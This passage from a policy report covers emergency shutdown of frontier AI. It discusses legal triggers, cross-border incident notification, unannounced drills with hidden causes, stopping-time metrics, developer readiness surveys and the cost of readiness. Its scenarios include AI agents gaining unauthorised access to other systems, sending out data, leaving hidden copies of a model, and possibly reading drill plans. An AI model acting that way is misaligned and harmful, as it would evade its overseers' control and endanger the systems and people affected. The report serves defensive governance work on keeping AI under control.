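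Leaving the decision to companies, as Kennedy proposed, prevents abuse by officials, but it also leaves it to the people who have the most to lose from a shutdown. OpenAI could have stopped its run on 27 June and chose not to.

Time limits make a broad trigger for emergency orders safer. Suppose a mistaken shutdown costs a developer and its customers $20 million a day. A three-day order would then cost $60 million, and a 45-day order would cost $900 million. It therefore makes sense to allow a short pause on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence for a longer one.

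Three days may be too short for a complicated case. OpenAI took ten days after the first run was stopped to find the last active checkpoint of its research model's family. But a judge could extend an order once officials knew more, and the company could present its side before the extension. The FRONTIER Act already has two stages, but 45 days is a long time for an order based on a preliminary finding. The same Secretary would also decide whether to renew it.

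### Emergencies that cross borders

An order to a developer can affect users everywhere, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June. But a country whose hospitals are under attack by an AI agent may have no authority over the company running the agent. If the attack came from a data centre abroad, the country could block traffic and clean its own machines, but would need another government's help to stop the agent at its source.

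Governments solved part of this problem for nuclear accidents. Only five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification. Under it, a country must tell others about an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. An AI version could require notice when an agent run from one country gains unauthorised access to systems in another. The trigger would be that access, so governments would not have to agree on a definition of loss of control.

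The Budapest Convention on cybercrime offers another model. It requires each member country to have a contact point that answers at any hour, mainly to help preserve and collect electronic evidence. Governments could authorize these contact points to pass on AI warnings too, but would need a separate arrangement with China, which has not joined the convention.

The British government wants to start with shared principles. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI and the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other things. Broad principles may be the most that rival governments can agree on at first, but an official facing an emergency would still need to know whom to call.

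Drafting agreements in advance, as Chatham House suggests, would help more in the first hours. Two governments could agree on what evidence a request must contain, which official may approve it, how long a foreign company must pause an agent, and who pays if the request was mistaken. They could begin with stolen credentials, since cancelling a password is easy and reveals few secrets. Rivals would find it harder to agree on inspecting each other's data centres, so an emergency plan should not depend on such inspections.

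Conflicts can also arise within one country. If California gains its shutdown power, it could order a company based there to switch off a model that a federal agency relies on. Even a correct order could cut off people who need the model for urgent work. State and federal officials would need to decide in advance who has the final say, because a developer that receives contradictory orders will probably wait for legal advice before acting.

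## How would anyone know the capacity works, and who would pay for it?

An official with clear authority to order a shutdown still needs a company that can carry it out. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI has said publicly that it can do one part of this, stopping the output of its research workloads, within 35 seconds of an order. In July, however, most of the delay came before anyone gave an order, so a useful test measures time from the start of the failure.

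### Drills with a hidden cause

Organisers can drill responders on a failure the responders haven't anticipated, although nobody can rehearse one that no one has imagined. A small group outside the response team picks the cause and keeps it secret. Staff know that drills happen, but not when. If the organisers choose start times at random, about three drills in four will start outside a 40-hour working week. That matters because real incidents also happen outside working hours, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which ran over a weekend.

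Responders will learn the habits of the people who organise the exercises, so it helps to draw scenarios at random. Suppose the organisers list six first signs of trouble (such as an odd bill or a complaint from another company), five places where the fault could be, four tools that might be broken and four complications, such as an absent manager. Drawing one item from each list gives 480 possible scenarios, many of which no organiser would have thought of. Responders pass if they stop the system, limit its reach, save the records and restore service, even if they can't name the cause.

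Most exercises are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through what they would do. These can show whether people know whom to call, but not whether an old model still loads. To test that, a developer has to roll back or shut down part of its real service. It could start with 1% of traffic and work up. One person should be able to call off the drill, and there should be a code phrase that means "this is a real emergency". Hospitals should probably join only once they have a tested fallback, though a developer that always leaves them out will never test the hardest part. Organisers should keep the drill plan off any system that the company's agents can read.

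### What to measure

Time to stop should be measured from the start of the fault until someone confirms that nothing is still running. Developers should report the slowest result as well as the median, because the slowest is the most worrying and may not affect the median. If nine drills take 20 minutes and the tenth takes three days, the median is still 20 minutes.

Organisers can plant harmless, marked programs as stand-ins for copies of a model and measure the share that a team finds. Planting only a few limits what the test can show. A team that finds all 20 planted programs can be 95% confident only that it would miss fewer than about 14% of similar ones, and real copies may be better hidden.

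The false-trip rate is the share of harmless activity that staff or automatic controls stop by mistake. It has to be reported with the other measures, because a team could achieve very short stopping times by stopping everything.

Evidence from full drills accumulates slowly. A developer that passes one every quarter for three years has 12 passes, which is enough to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 22%. If six developers ran comparable drills and pooled the results, 72 passes would lower that limit to about 4% for the group's average failure rate. The systems will change during those three years, but both calculations assume that they stay the same.

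### A sample exercise

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and no regulator or developer has adopted them. A company is running 500 agents in an internal evaluation. At a random hour, the organisers of a drill make five of the agents start sending data to a dummy outside company that the organisers control. They have also planted 20 marked programs and 10 dummy credentials around the company's systems, and they switch off the staff's usual messaging platform.

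| What the organisers measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Start of the fault to first alert | 30 minutes |
| Alert to stopping all five agents | 30 minutes |
| Alert to cancelling all 10 credentials | 2 hours |
| Planted programs found within a day | 19 of 20 |
| Unaffected agents stopped by mistake | No more than 25 of 495 |
| Records | Match the organisers' own hidden log |
| Service restored on a fallback model | 12 hours |

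The team has to meet every mark, because a fast stop does much less good if a stolen credential still works. OpenAI's on-call staff would have missed the second mark on 27 June, when they let the run continue.

### What developers have published

The best public comparison is a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It asked whether each company had:

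- tested a global rollback within 12 hours
- tested a rapid restriction of a model's abilities
- held a full live drill in the past year
- written an emergency plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster
- set up 24-hour contacts with government agencies

Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, the Chinese developer whose model Hugging Face used in July, ticked every item. OpenAI wrote instead that it has formal plans, response leads and on-call rotations, and can roll back models quickly. It cited the GPT-4o rollback as an example, which took about 24 hours, twice the survey's limit. Anthropic pointed to its published policies. The results include no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

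The companies supplied these answers themselves. Z.ai got a D- overall and has no published safety framework. It ticked the same boxes in the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so a single drill in late 2025 might account for both answers. OpenAI also gave the same example in both years.

Companies' written commitments were weak in December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored their escalation procedures. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because it commits to "regular safety drills" that test its emergency plans. Anthropic, xAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less.

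Several companies have revised their frameworks since then. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic had given its security and safeguards staff the role of "AI Incident Commander" and was training relevant employees in incident response. Google's April 2026 version still didn't make clear which internal body could halt a deployment without the company's executives. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 Preparedness Framework in September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, has a section on incident response and disclosure. No developer seems to have published the results of a drill.

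### What governments and companies have rehearsed

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI exercise with industry in June 2024. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, looking for ways to share information and collaborate. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), and CISA kept the scenario's details private. An official said the scenario dealt with "threats we are seeing now", so the exercise was a poor test of readiness for unexpected failures.

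The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation closer to a drill in which the cause is hidden from the players. They played US government departments and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure came later, so the players had to act before they knew what kind of crisis it was.

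The most detailed recent findings come from Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. They ran exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the governments lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

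Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Acting against a company the state had funded meant admitting a failure. They thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than broad public warnings.

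Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese emergency guidelines from September 2025 that sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity and call for providers to review their own responses afterwards. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues recommended regular government drills, with officials revising their plans after each one.

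AI companies also hold their own exercises. OpenAI confirmed this to Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, while Anthropic declined to comment. The planning Curi describes may be sensible for the companies, but it won't stop an agent, because it is mostly about politics after a disaster, particularly educating members of Congress.

### What readiness costs

Apart from OpenAI's two-week training pause and the 20% compute overhead that Constantin reports for its monitoring, no developer seems to have published what it spends on spare servers, retained models, duty staff, drills or false alarms. The table gives rough estimates for a service that runs on 1,000 servers.

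| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | 100 servers with eight chips each, at $3 per chip per hour | $21 million |
| Retained models | 50 checkpoints of 2 terabytes, at 2 cents per gigabyte per month | $24,000 |
| Round-the-clock staff | Three posts, which take about 16 people, at $500,000 each | $8 million |
| Live drills | Four a year, each idling 1,000 servers for two hours | $190,000 |
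| False alarms | 198 a year, each stopping 50 servers for an hour | $240,000 |

Keeping old models costs almost nothing, but the spare servers needed to run them are expensive. In the earlier rollback example, having 500 spare servers instead of 100 saved 16 hours. At these prices, the extra servers would cost another $84 million a year. The real cost could be much lower because spare servers, unlike a nuclear plant's portable pump, can be used between emergencies, for research that staff are willing to interrupt.

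The break-even formula used for FLEX also applies to the $8 million duty team. Assume that a serious incident would do $2 billion of harm, $200 million of it to the developer, and that the team would prevent half the harm.

- For everyone together: $8 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.8% a year, or 1 in 125
- For the developer alone: $8 million ÷ $100 million = 8% a year, or about 1 in 12

If the true chance is 3% a year, the team prevents an average of $30 million of harm a year, nearly four times its cost. A company that counts only its own losses still would not hire it. If drills show that the team would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the first threshold doubles to 1.6%.

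Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major AI event within six to twelve months. If they are right, and the event is equally likely to start at any of ten developers, each developer has at least a 10% chance per year of it starting there. That risk would justify the team even if a developer considered only its own interests. But the estimate rests on a forecast, and nobody has measured how often incidents of this size happen.

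### Who should pay

Each developer should pay for stopping its own systems, since only its staff know them well enough to do it. But this spending puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. With a 20% overhead, it pays $120 for computing that costs a less careful rival $100. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had made their new conditions depend on competitors. Anthropic argues that strong measures by one company could be counterproductive if its rivals don't follow. That is a reasonable argument for common rules, but it also suggests that when competition is close, voluntary spending on readiness will be among the first things a company cuts.

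A shared industry body could run drills, keep responders on call and reserve computing power, much as the nuclear depots hold equipment for every plant. If a shared team cost $24 million a year, ten developers could split the bill at $2.4 million each. A developer that left would save its fee and still benefit when the team stopped an incident elsewhere, while the other nine would each pay about $2.7 million. US nuclear plants avoided this problem because the NRC required all of them to arrange off-site support. Developers would also have to give outsiders access to their systems, and some of those outsiders might work for competitors.

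Insurers could charge less to companies that pass drills, which would reward readiness without a new law. But insurers have few past losses to base their prices on, and an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has little reason to care about the other $1.5 billion of a $2 billion disaster.

The case for public money is strongest where most of the benefit goes to people other than whoever pays, as with a national contact directory, independent experts or backup capacity for hospitals. Gekker and colleagues favour public investment in security that companies cannot justify commercially. Some of them disclose that they work for firms that could profit from such spending. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments both to set safety requirements and to encourage investment in cyber defence, where maintenance and recovery have long been underfunded. As a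 developer, OpenAI would benefit from sharing that cost. A levy on developers, based on revenue or computing power, would be fairer than general taxation and harder to avoid than a voluntary fee.

A levy would also be easier on small developers. The $8 million team would cost an $8 billion company 0.1% of its revenue but a $50 million company 16%. Instead of running its own team, a small developer could buy round-the-clock cover from its cloud provider, which already controls the machines. Small companies also need to know the rules. Nolan (2026) reported on their frustration with unpublished federal rules in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Regulators can publish what a drill measures and the score needed to pass, and keep only the scenario secret.

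### Audits and voluntary commitments

Voluntary arrangements can give outsiders extensive access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a good deal of private information. A new law might have taken years to secure the same access. But the companies chose whether to take part and which private information METR could publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

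Mandatory audits would reach companies that would rather not take part, but their value depends on what they examine. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers whether it followed its procedures but not how well they worked. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers' compliance with its law. A company could pass either kind of check with a well-written emergency plan that would fail outside working hours.

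The better requirement would be an annual unannounced drill that outsiders design and watch, with the main results made public. The NRC left drills out of its 2019 rule, but AI regulators have more reason to insist on them because AI systems change so quickly. If companies are fined for failing, they will push for easy drills and hide bad results. Regulators should instead punish companies for skipping or misreporting a drill, and give those that fail 90 days to fix the problem and try again.
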